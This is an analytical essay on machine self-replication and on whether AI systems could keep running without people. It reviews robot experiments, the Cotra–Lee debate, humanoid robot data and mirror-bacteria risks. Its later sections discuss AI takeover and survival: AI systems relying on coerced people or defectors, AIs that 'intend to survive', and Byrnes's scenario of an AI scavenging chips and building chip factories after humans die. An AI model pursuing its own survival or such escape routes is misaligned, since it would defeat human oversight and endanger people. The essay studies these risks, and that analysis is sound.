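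The robot reproduced an arrangement of four cubes without an operator, but people had made the cubes, including their motors, and placed new ones at fixed feeding points as the robot used them up. Power came through the base plate. Every cube carried the full program for replication, so the new tower got its description along with its parts, and nothing in the system did the job of von Neumann's copier.

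The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005. A RepRap is a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of molten plastic, including many of its own parts. *Machine copies itself*, an article in The Engineer, reported the first success, in which team member Vik Olliver printed a set of these parts in Auckland and assembled them himself. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells's doctoral thesis on the printer's mechanical design, describes the resulting machine as a working copy of the original.

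The RepRap project says its printer can make 70% of its own parts, but the figure depends heavily on how the parts are counted. In two early models, plastic pieces made up 48% of all the components. A later model called Snappy reached 73% by volume, partly because its designer replaced belts and bearings with printed racks and gears. On any count, the rest includes metal rods, nuts, motors and electronics, and some builders used roller-skate bearings. The project planned to raise the share by having later models print their own circuitry, though not their chips, and then to try printing transistors.

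Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that, by the project's own estimate, about 4,500 of the machines existed after two and a half years. Growing from one machine to 4,500 takes about twelve doublings, or one every eleven weeks. But people assembled all the machines and bought the parts that weren't printed, so the growth mostly reflects hobbyists' demand for a cheap 3D printer.

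Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) argues that Bowyer was wrong to insist on self-reliance, since it made the printers less robust and hard to calibrate. Bees don't make everything they need, and a printer can likewise rely on a factory for cheap aluminium bars. That is good advice for anyone who wants a printer, and it partly explains why closure has stayed low. On Earth, where a better bearing costs very little, hardly anyone has had a commercial reason to build a machine that does without one. RepRap's record is therefore weak evidence about how high closure could go if somebody needed it.

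### MIT's voxel robots

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Neil Gershenfeld's group builds both structures and robots from small lattice blocks called voxels. *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* (MIT News, 2022) describes robots made of a few voxels in a row that move like inchworms and carry more voxels into place. The blocks share power and data, so the robots need no wires. The group also wrote software to decide whether a robot should continue the structure, build another robot like itself, or build a bigger one that can reach further, a choice earlier builders had not faced.

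At that point the joints were too weak. Gershenfeld said the group was almost able to have one robot make another that walked away, and he thought a fully autonomous system was years off.

Two years later one robot did build another. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024), in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, replaced the magnetic joints with solder that melts when a small heater in the module switches on. Each robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. The first robot picks up a module, swings round, stacks it on the last one and waits about six minutes for the solder to melt and set. The seven joints take about 42 minutes, not counting movement. When the new robot grows too tall for its builder to reach the top, it bends down so that the builder can attach the next module, then moves out of the way. Once the new robot was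 complete, the two robots passed voxels to each other and built a short beam that could hold a robot's weight.

This is probably the clearest case so far of a robot making a useful copy of itself, because the copy did the same job as the original. But it still needed a lot of human help. Someone put each module into the feeding position by hand and wired power to the new robot. The motors were shop-bought hobby servos, the controllers were ordinary microchips, and a central computer sent commands over Wi-Fi. The team built the construction blocks partly from circuit boards, which they ordered from a manufacturer for less than 30 cents a face.

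### Columbia's bars and triangles

Lipson has since moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory studies what it calls robot metabolism. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues set two conditions for it in *Robot Metabolism* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The robot must grow using only its own abilities or those of robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and the kinds of parts it already has. Their module is the Truss Link, a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end. Each bar contains its own motors, battery and controller, and its materials cost more than $200.

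In the main experiment, six loose bars crawled together into a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into a flat shape like a diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded up against an obstacle into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped a bar with a dead battery and replaced it.

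A person controlled the bars with a keyboard in every physical experiment, but the folding step was still hard. The team made 37 attempts while it adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the bars first formed a tetrahedron on the sixth try.

Wyder and colleagues suggest that the bars could also "grow" on their own while moving at random. In their 2,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, the diamond with a tail appeared 44.3% of the time and the tetrahedron never did. This result is compatible with the tetrahedron having any chance of forming per run from zero to roughly 0.15%. The team reasons that because the operator managed the fold, random movement eventually would too. That may be true, but it is little evidence about whether such robots could spread.

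The experiment most like reproduction got less attention. A tetrahedron made of six bars, with a seventh as a walking stick, stood on a raised platform. It reached down through a slot and lifted the middle of a flat group of bars so they could close up into a new tetrahedron. The team needed 61 trials to find a set-up that worked, and then succeeded in three of ten attempts. The new tetrahedron had no walking stick, so it would have to find one before it could help form others in the same way.

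A robot "consumes" another by attaching its bars whole. An animal that ate this way would have to find finished limbs, each with working muscles and nerves.

The laboratory's newest modules are thick plastic triangles made by Sylvester Zhang, a master's student. In March 2026, a Financial Times reporter watched him demonstrate eight of them in a university hallway. When Zhang started a program on his laptop, the triangles moved towards each other and snapped together into a snakelike chain. The chain rose, folded into two tetrahedra and split.

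The newspaper called this reproduction, which seems generous because the test began with eight loose triangles and no parent. To complete the life cycle, one of the tetrahedra would have to collect more triangles, form them into a new snake and start the next round, and the report doesn't describe this happening. The test is still an advance on the keyboard-driven bars, because a program ran the folding that the bars' operator had struggled with. When the reporter asked Zhang whether he had created life, he said it was "very early days".

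Other work from 2026 made modular robots tougher without bringing them closer to replication. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* describes robots from Northwestern University whose modules each have a motor, a battery and a circuit board. In simulations, the robots keep moving after losing whole limbs. The researchers assembled the robots from body plans that software had evolved.

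### Motors and electronics from Moon rock

Alex Ellery, an engineer who directs a centre for self-replication research at Carleton University in Ottawa, is working on ways to make the motors and electronics that other projects buy. He argues that drills, rovers, milling machines and printers all consist of electronically controlled motors, so a printer like RepRap that could also make motors and electronics could make nearly any machine, including another printer. He wants to do this with minerals found on the Moon.

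Making motors from lunar materials looks feasible. Lunar soil contains iron for the cores and aluminium for the wire, since copper is scarce there, and coils can replace permanent magnets. Ellery's group has 3D-printed parts of motors, including magnetic cores of plastic filled with iron powder, but it does not seem to have reported a complete motor made from real or simulated lunar minerals.

For electronics, Ellery proposes going back to vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. Inside a tube, heated metal gives off electrons into a vacuum, and a charged grid controls how many reach a plate. A tube needs only a few metals and some glass or ceramic, all of which can be much less pure than the materials in a chip, and the Moon already has a vacuum. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) mentions that the same effect could generate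 electricity in place of solar cells, with mirrors focusing sunlight to heat the metal. Ellery also suggests that simple nuclear reactors could be made from lunar material.

Using tubes instead of transistors would greatly reduce computing power. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed nearly 30 tonnes and drew around 150 kilowatts. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, and replacing each with a tube would take the tubes of more than four million ENIACs. Ellery hopes to need far fewer tubes by building small neural networks directly into the circuits. These networks could be enough to steer a drill or run a furnace, but they would not be enough to run a modern AI system.

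So a replicator along Ellery's lines could perhaps make all its own parts without much intelligence, while a machine that runs advanced AI needs chips it can't make. One imported computer could partly solve this problem by directing many tube-controlled machines by radio, much as a central computer directs MIT's robots. The imported mass per machine would be tiny, but the machines would lose their central intelligence when the imported chips failed, unless someone sent new ones.

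Ellery calls self-replication a near-term capability and titled an earlier paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. The published hardware doesn't support "imminent". Making a motor core falls far short of refining the iron for it, and even further short of having a machine do both unattended. Lipson's laboratory has also begun working with raw materials, baking imitation Moon dust in an oven to make building parts. The Financial Times reporter who heard the results in March 2026 thought the experiments did not sound particularly successful.

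### How far up the scale?

These projects fit on a single scale, running from joining ready-made modules to building everything out of raw material.

| What the machine does | Furthest example | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Joins finished modules with magnets | Cornell's cubes; Columbia's bars and triangles | All the modules; steering, for the bars |
| Joins finished modules with solder and builds a robot that does the same work | MIT, 2024 | All the modules, feeding by hand, some wiring |
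| Makes its plastic parts from refined plastic | RepRap | Plastic, metal parts, motors, chips, all assembly |
| Makes its motors and simple electronics | Separate components only (Ellery) | Nearly everything else |
| Makes most of its mass from raw rock | A design on paper (Borgue and Hein) | Chips and other microelectronics |
| Makes all of itself from raw rock | None | Nothing |

The scale tracks only where the parts come from. On assembly, MIT's robot is well ahead of RepRap, which can't put together anything.

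No machine has built a working copy of itself from raw material, or made the motors, bearings and chips for its own copy, even from refined metal and silicon. No machine has made a full set of its parts and assembled them without human hands. No result from 2026 appears to have changed this, and the year's clearest advance, Zhang's triangles, belongs in the top row of the table.

Researchers in the field say much the same. Sándor Fekete, a computer scientist in Braunschweig who has worked with the MIT group, called self-replication "something that only nature has really achieved so far". Xenobots, described in Brown's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (2021), are not an exception, because they are clusters of natural frog cells. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told the Financial Times that the demonstrations "are very simple as compared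 to the promise". Mark Yim of the University of Pennsylvania, who wrote in 2000 that modular robots promised to be versatile, affordable and reliable, said in 2026 that "they can't do anything, they're super expensive and they break all the time".

Yim says the bottleneck is now hardware rather than computation. In 2020, by contrast, Borgue and Hein cited the immaturity of AI as the main limit on self-replicating probes, and they left some of the navigation to people on Earth. If Yim is right, closure in information has improved much more than closure in matter, which has barely improved at all, and better AI will help mainly if it can design and run better factories.

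Twenty years of slow progress isn't strong evidence that replication is very hard, because few people have been trying. The Columbia project passed from one graduate student to another, and its robots cost about as much as a used car. The field may attract more money later. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, Lipson argues that people won't be able to maintain all the robots they come to rely on, so the robots will have to look after themselves. If he is right, companies will have reason to pay for self-repair long before anyone wants replication, and self-repair needs many of the same abilities. More money is less likely to help robots make their own chips, because companies have already spent enormous sums on chipmaking and the factories have become larger and more complicated.

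The first premise of the separation claim is that machines can multiply off Earth. No machine can yet multiply even on Earth with parts available nearby, so for now people keep their advantage in repair and reproduction.

The failure to fit a replicator into one machine matters less because industry as a whole already replicates itself. Mines, smelters, toolmakers and chip factories together produce every part needed to build more of them. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to help build its robots for decades. This system has nearly complete closure at the scale of a planet, because people do the jobs in it that machines can't. An AI system that could take over those jobs could use existing industry as its self-replicating machine, without having to invent a new one.

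## Could AI systems keep running and multiply without people?

Whether AI could use existing industry to multiply depends on how much of the work people still do. People now do the essential work at nearly every step, which is their clearest advantage over machines. This advantage does not depend on being adapted to Earth. Machines would need people just as much if people lived in sealed habitats on Mars and ran the only chip factories, and people would lose the advantage if robots ran a complete chip industry in Arizona, even though people can breathe the air there.

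### What keeps an AI system running

An AI system in use is a large number of chips in a building, with power coming in and heat going out.

| Need | What people do | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Deliver fuel, balance the grid, repair lines and transformers | Most grids would probably fail within days or weeks |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and filters, treat the water | Chips would shut down within minutes of a cooling failure |
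| Spare parts | Find faults, swap power supplies, memory and cables | Computing capacity would shrink over months and years |
| New chips | Run and repair the fabs (chip factories), build their machines | Existing chips would have no replacements, but could last for years |
| Mines and refineries | Dig, purify and test materials | Factories would stop when their stocks ran out |
| Transport | Load, drive, sail, maintain ports and roads | Factories would stop sooner |

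These times are rough estimates, but AI systems would lose most of their power long before they ran out of chips. A data centre that loses grid power switches to batteries and then to diesel generators, which usually have enough fuel for a day or two. Solar farms and hydroelectric dams could run for much longer, but someone would have to disconnect them from the failed grid and wire them to the data centre.

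New chips have the longest supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. The silicon crystals used for chips grow from a melt held in crucibles of very pure quartz. Most of that quartz comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped work in 2024. ASML has over 40,000 employees, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, has over 80,000. Thousands of other companies supply these two, and nobody seems to have published a headcount for the whole chain.

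Copying software onto computers that already exist is quick and cheap, whereas building new computers takes this entire chain.

### Two forecasts and a survey

In *Self-sufficient AI*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a test for when this dependence will have ended. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and published the test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI is self-sufficient by this test if AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they had at that moment. In terms of closure, the system as a whole would have to supply all its own needs, but no single machine would have to do so.

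To keep running indefinitely, as the test requires, AI systems would have to repair their equipment, build more of it, and find substitutes as easily obtained materials ran out. They would also have to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. An AI clever enough to run a power station could still fail the test if nobody had given it robots to do the work. Cotra doesn't expect this lack of robots to last, because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will hurry to automate their own operations. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology worked.

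Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, a summary of an interview, gives her account of how the last stage could happen quickly. AI systems would use human workers to build robot bodies, and within a year or two they could be running chip factories, making repairs and gathering raw materials without human labour.

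Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated Cotra in the magazine Asterisk in 2026 (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, while Cotra gives it better than even odds within 10. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that he has already seen robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier he wrote about Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches at walking pace. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He suspects some mix of repair costs, engineering and thin profits.

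A third estimate is longer than either of these but deserves much less weight. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, such as self-repair, resource acquisition and self-replication. He had language models rate how hard each would be to achieve, from 1 (months to a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century), under four conditions: with people on hand, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space. He concluded that AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent of human support.

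Yamakawa ran the exercise five times, three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini. In four runs, the task got harder as people withdrew, and was hardest in space. In the fifth, Gemini reversed the order and rated space the easiest, with most technologies a few decades away. Yamakawa takes this result seriously and suggests reasons for it, including plentiful sunlight and freedom from regulation. But the same model had given the opposite answer in the run before, so the ratings don't seem to measure anything stable. He also dates all five runs to July 2023, before Google had released Gemini. The condition for space assumes that people have already solved the basic problems of building there, but whether they can is a large part of the question. His list of technologies is useful, but the predicted dates provide very little information, and Yamakawa himself warns against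 trusting the predictions too much.

### Hands, wear and repair

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have little to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what cameras miss.

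Evidence from late 2026 favours Cotra on dexterity. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the human hand, and that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robotics, can teach itself to paint with a robot arm. AgiLink, a Chinese company that has made over 15,000 robot hands, says it has one that can sense touch over its whole surface (City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*). This evidence calls for some caution, because a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

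Lee's other objection, that robots break too soon, has held up better. Tesla began early production of its Optimus humanoid in October 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk told investors the remaining problems included the AI and making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Musk called the hand the main issue, because fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

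Companies are making more robots, but nobody knows exactly how many. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two research firms' counts of worldwide humanoid shipments, 19,100 and just over 22,000. It also reports a Chinese alliance's claim of over 30,000 from China alone. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's figure above 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled models from its count of about 18,000 humanoids built by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

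Forecasts for the whole of 2026 vary just as widely. Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 figure, expects worldwide shipments of more than 50,000 (Южаков, in *Почему человекоподобные роботы плохо продаются*), while China expects to produce more than 100,000 (Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). Counterpoint found that first-half shipments were nearly four times those of a year earlier. Unitree's average price also fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025, Hindustan Times reports.

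Cotra asked Lee whether people should simply extrapolate if robots had good enough bodies and output doubled every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing but not for repair. Repair matters because the number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts. If factories build 50,000 robots in 2026 and double production every year, they will have built about 100 million by the end of 2036, including 51 million in that year alone. Nearly all of the 100 million will still be working if robots last five years, but only about 4 million will be if they last a month.

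Robots that build robots face a stricter condition, since each must do more work in its lifetime than it takes to replace it. Suppose all of Unitree's average price ultimately pays for labour, at 40 yuan an hour. Then one robot takes about 4,200 hours of human work to make. A robot working at 40% of human speed would need about 10,400 hours to do that work, or 14 months without a break. This estimate is very crude, because the price also covers profits and no robot can do most of the jobs involved. Even so, a robot that wore out in a month would fall far short of replacing itself.

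### How robots do at work

Most humanoid robots aren't doing ordinary jobs. Yuzhakov, the founder of a robot company, cites Counterpoint figures showing that over 60% go to entertainment, research and producing training data, and only 5% to warehouse logistics.

One of the more detailed factory records comes from ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, where 15 humanoid robots load and unload parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports about 1,000 hours of running time after a year, over 60,000 parts and a success rate above 98%. The robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At the robots' pace, one robot would need about 600 hours to handle 60,000 parts, so the 1,000 hours is probably the total for the whole group, or less than 70 hours per robot in a year. At 40 seconds a part, a 98% success rate means a failure about every half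 hour.

In other trials, robots have lasted longer on very narrow tasks. A Figure 02 robot worked for over 1,250 hours across 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading 90,000 metal parts in an area that BMW had prepared for it (Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*). In November 2026, six AgiBot robots tried a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store, and four finished. Of the other two, one could not stock shelves, and one walked out of the shop after it could not get round a full rubbish bin (Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*).

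Engineers are trying to make robots more durable and easier to repair. Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last for 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные*. At one bend every two seconds, that would be about 15 months of continuous use, or nearly four years of eight-hour days. A Japanese company has developed an "ambulance" for repairing humanoids on the spot (James, 2026, *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs*). To be self-sufficient, though, robots would have to do the repairs and make the replacement joints themselves.

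In a bolder forecast that supports Cotra's side, Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot would be able to assemble others like itself. He may be right, but assembly is the part of replication where robots have already made the most progress. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts (易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*), and a robot that could put them together would still need someone to make the parts.

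### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning, and much of this knowledge isn't in any book. An AI that had read every textbook would face the same problem.

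Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, so the AIs would already have the knowledge when they needed it. Or the AIs will be good enough at learning to do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be so profitable, since he expects fabs to have automated most of the routine work already and to keep people mainly for when something breaks. Cotra replies that AI companies want chips faster than TSMC is adding capacity, so anything that helps build more fabs is worth a great deal. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable but suspects that the real shortage is expertise.

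TSMC's experience in Arizona partly supports each view. In 2023 the company postponed production at its first fab there because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The plant now makes advanced chips. Know-how was hard to move, as Lee would expect, but moving it took a few years rather than decades. But TSMC could send people who already had the knowledge. An AI without people would have to rely on what it had learned before they were gone, which would depend largely on how much fabs record and how much of that they let AI systems see.

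### The last 1%, and how many people it takes

Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, with a person nearby to bring parts and fix jams. It is often cheaper to automate 95 or 99% of a job and pay someone for the rest than to build a robot that can do everything. He expects people to keep jobs such as climbing telephone poles or crawling through tight spaces to connect fibre. These jobs are also scattered, so if the machines need something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

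Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will handle these remaining tasks. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to be automated in the same way. The comparison is reasonable, but a poor repair can stop a power station, which is more serious than a poor answer from a chatbot. Lee notes that Waymo's cars handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and that the time needed to reach 99.99% was unpredictable.

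If every step still needed a few people, a hundredfold cut in human labour would leave AI dependent on humans, but that dependence would give people less protection. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee seems to agree. Automating 99% of the work of 50 million people would leave work for 500,000. Cotra warns that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep AI running. Lee doesn't think it would fall that far while robots still needed help. He believes that tens of millions of people would be needed even in a society where AI made all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions.

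The guess of tens of millions is hard to check, partly because "need" can mean two things. It can mean AI's proportional share of the workers in mining, shipping and electricity, which might be quite modest because AI accounts for a small share of what those industries produce. It can also mean everyone whose work AI relies on, including the full crew of a ship that carries only some of its cargo for data centres. Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and she wants someone to map every step and track the number over time. Tracking it would be more useful than another forecast, since it would show the human advantage shrinking years before it disappeared.

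People could use AI systems' dependence on them to bargain. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this leverage, though he warns that doing so could cause conflict with AI systems that intend to survive. But having leverage would not guarantee that people stay in control. Plantation owners relied on enslaved people for almost all their labour and still ruled them for generations. Planned Obsolescence argues that AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

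### Starting again from scrap

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that a small AI population could survive on far less than today's large one needs. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving one AI as capable as John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts. He estimates that homes and data centres hold hundreds of millions of usable chips. Solar panels last for 25 or 30 years, and students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal. The AI could take as long as it liked to work out how to make chips.

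An AI could also make chips in a simpler way. Companies design their supply chains to keep costs down, but an AI with no competitors wouldn't have to. Byrnes suggests electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern directly with a beam of electrons. The machines are much easier to build than ASML's but far too slow for commercial chip production, so an AI could make up for their slowness by filling enormous warehouses with them.

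A critic replied that the robots, chips and solar panels all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The grid would fail first, leaving the AI with no power to build anything. Byrnes answered that he had chosen solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The critic then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, but slowly and painfully. Earlier, the critic had guessed that robot production without human civilisation would take at least 300 to 3,000 years. Another commenter doubted that even a human mind with 10,000 robots could easily last more than a few years and eventually make new chips.

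The claim about weeks or months looks wrong for solar-powered equipment, but taking centuries to rebuild would be a serious problem. Suppose the AI finds 100 million chips and 5% of the remaining chips fail permanently each year. It would have nearly 8 million after 50 years, about 600,000 after 100 years, and about 20 after 300 years. If only 1% fail each year, almost 5 million would still work after 300 years, and chips in dry storage might last even longer. So the AI would probably keep running if it could make even crude chips within a century, but it may well stop running if that takes several centuries.

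Byrnes also assumes that one chip can run both a mind of von Neumann's ability and the robots. Today's leading models need many chips working together and have shown nothing like the skill needed to rebuild an industry by hand. If AI became that efficient, however, it would no longer need Lee's hundreds of millions of robots to outlive people, and might be able to start with two robots and a street full of abandoned electronics.

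## Does the argument cover synthetic organisms and microscopic machines?

Robots can't easily copy themselves because they need chips, motors and bearings, which nature doesn't supply. A bacterium makes all its own parts from carbon, nitrogen, water and a few minerals, and in warm broth it can become two in about 20 minutes. The argument about space assumes that synthetic life will be made of metal and silicon, which gain little from rain, soil or oxygen, but a designed organism, or a microscopic machine that fed on living things, would need materials from the biosphere.

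### Xenobots

The best-known designed organism that reproduces is the xenobot, a clump of cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, less than a millimetre across. The cells come from the part of a frog embryo that would become skin. They stick together in a dish of salt water, and after a few days they grow beating hairs that let the clump swim. The cells have the ordinary frog genome. *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here* explains that the same genome can lead to a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on where the cells are.

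In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and their colleagues put a dozen xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they swept some of these cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 or so cells could develop into new swimmers in about five days. Ball-shaped parents produced two generations at most. The team then used a program to search simulated shapes for a better one. The search found a C shape, which scoops up more cells, and parents cut to that shape produced up to four generations.

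In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues describe xenobots as "self-powered, self-driving, self-repairing, self-replicating". "Self-replicating" needs qualifying, because the researchers had to supply fresh cells from frog embryos for each generation. Similarly, the Penroses' plywood shapes could copy themselves only while somebody kept adding more plywood. Xenobots also don't eat, so they live for a week or two on the yolk stored in their cells. They don't pass on their shape either, because loose cells clump into a ball whatever the parent looks like.

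Xenobots are no threat, because one that escaped into a pond would find no loose embryo cells and would soon starve. But they show how much a builder gains by starting with living material. Every cell already has a power supply, a repair system and a full set of instructions, while people had to provide nearly all of these for the robots at MIT and Columbia.

### Building a cell from parts

Xenobots are made from evolved cells, and nobody has yet built a self-reproducing cell from non-living parts. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium with only 473 genes. They synthesized its genome chemically but had to put it into an existing bacterium, which supplied everything else. Other groups start with purified molecules that can read DNA and make proteins in a test tube, but the ribosomes, which build the proteins, usually come from living bacteria.

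The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop in Washington where speakers still considered both a synthetic ribosome and an artificial cell significant technical challenges. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports a more pessimistic view from British experts at a roundtable, who thought that nobody understands how to turn a collection of biological molecules into a working cell that copies itself.

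The first synthetic cell with ordinary chemistry would probably compete poorly with wild bacteria, which have been evolving to find food and survive attack for more than three billion years. A cell built from mirror-image molecules might escape much of that competition.

### Why mirror bacteria worry biologists

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property chemists call chirality. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and all of these molecules would have to flip at once.

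In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to make mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarised a technical report of about 300 pages that many of them had also worked on. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

They worry that mirror bacteria could escape their natural enemies, which recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Immune systems could also have trouble, because in experiments mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies.

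A mirror bacterium would also have a handicap, since much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. It could still use nutrients that have no handedness, but these are scarcer. Whether it spread would depend on whether it gained more from having fewer enemies than it lost from having less food. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day and that predators and viruses kill half of them every day, so their numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that took two days to double but lost only 10% a day would multiply about 1,400-fold in a month. If it took more than a week to double, it would die out. (These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium.)

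A similar argument applies to infection. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would get in the same way and then keep growing. They can't rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

If the concerns about mirror bacteria are right, being adapted to Earth would protect people less than usual. Human immune systems are adapted to the bacteria humans evolved with, and a mirror bacterium would be a new threat that could thrive in the same conditions as humans.

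### What critics answered

Mirror molecules would fit badly with ordinary ones, which could hinder mirror bacteria as well as help them. Many disease-causing bacteria harm people with molecules that lock onto human cells, and the mirror versions might not work. The British roundtable raised this point and concluded that nobody knows whether this loss would outweigh the bacteria's ability to evade immune systems. Adamala and colleagues reply that bacteria wouldn't need such specialised molecules if the immune system failed to stop them. The roundtable itself accepted that even a little growth inside the body could be harmful.

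The evidence on immune evasion is also thinner than the evidence on antibiotics. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) notes that sugar chains on the surface of cells help immune systems tell friend from foe, and that the handedness of these chains already varies between species. An immune system might therefore be better at detecting mirror bacteria than the warning suggests. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that this should be fairly easy to test in a laboratory. The test would need only mirror molecules, not a mirror organism.

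Computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. The British experts thought some would, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) limits these to a few drugs that either have no handedness or contain both mirror-image forms. These views are compatible, and the difference matters less than it seems to because even if antibiotics worked in patients, nobody could treat a forest with them.

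The Washington workshop was held at the request of a fund set up to continue the discussion that the 2024 warning began. Several people who had written the warning spoke, but participants still held a range of views on how dangerous mirror cells would be. Some thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating one. Others pointed out that biologists study the organisms that survived, while the fossil record is full of ones that didn't, so people may overestimate how easily a new kind of organism would establish itself. That is a fair point, but even a 99% failure rate would not be very reassuring if several laboratories made several strains each.

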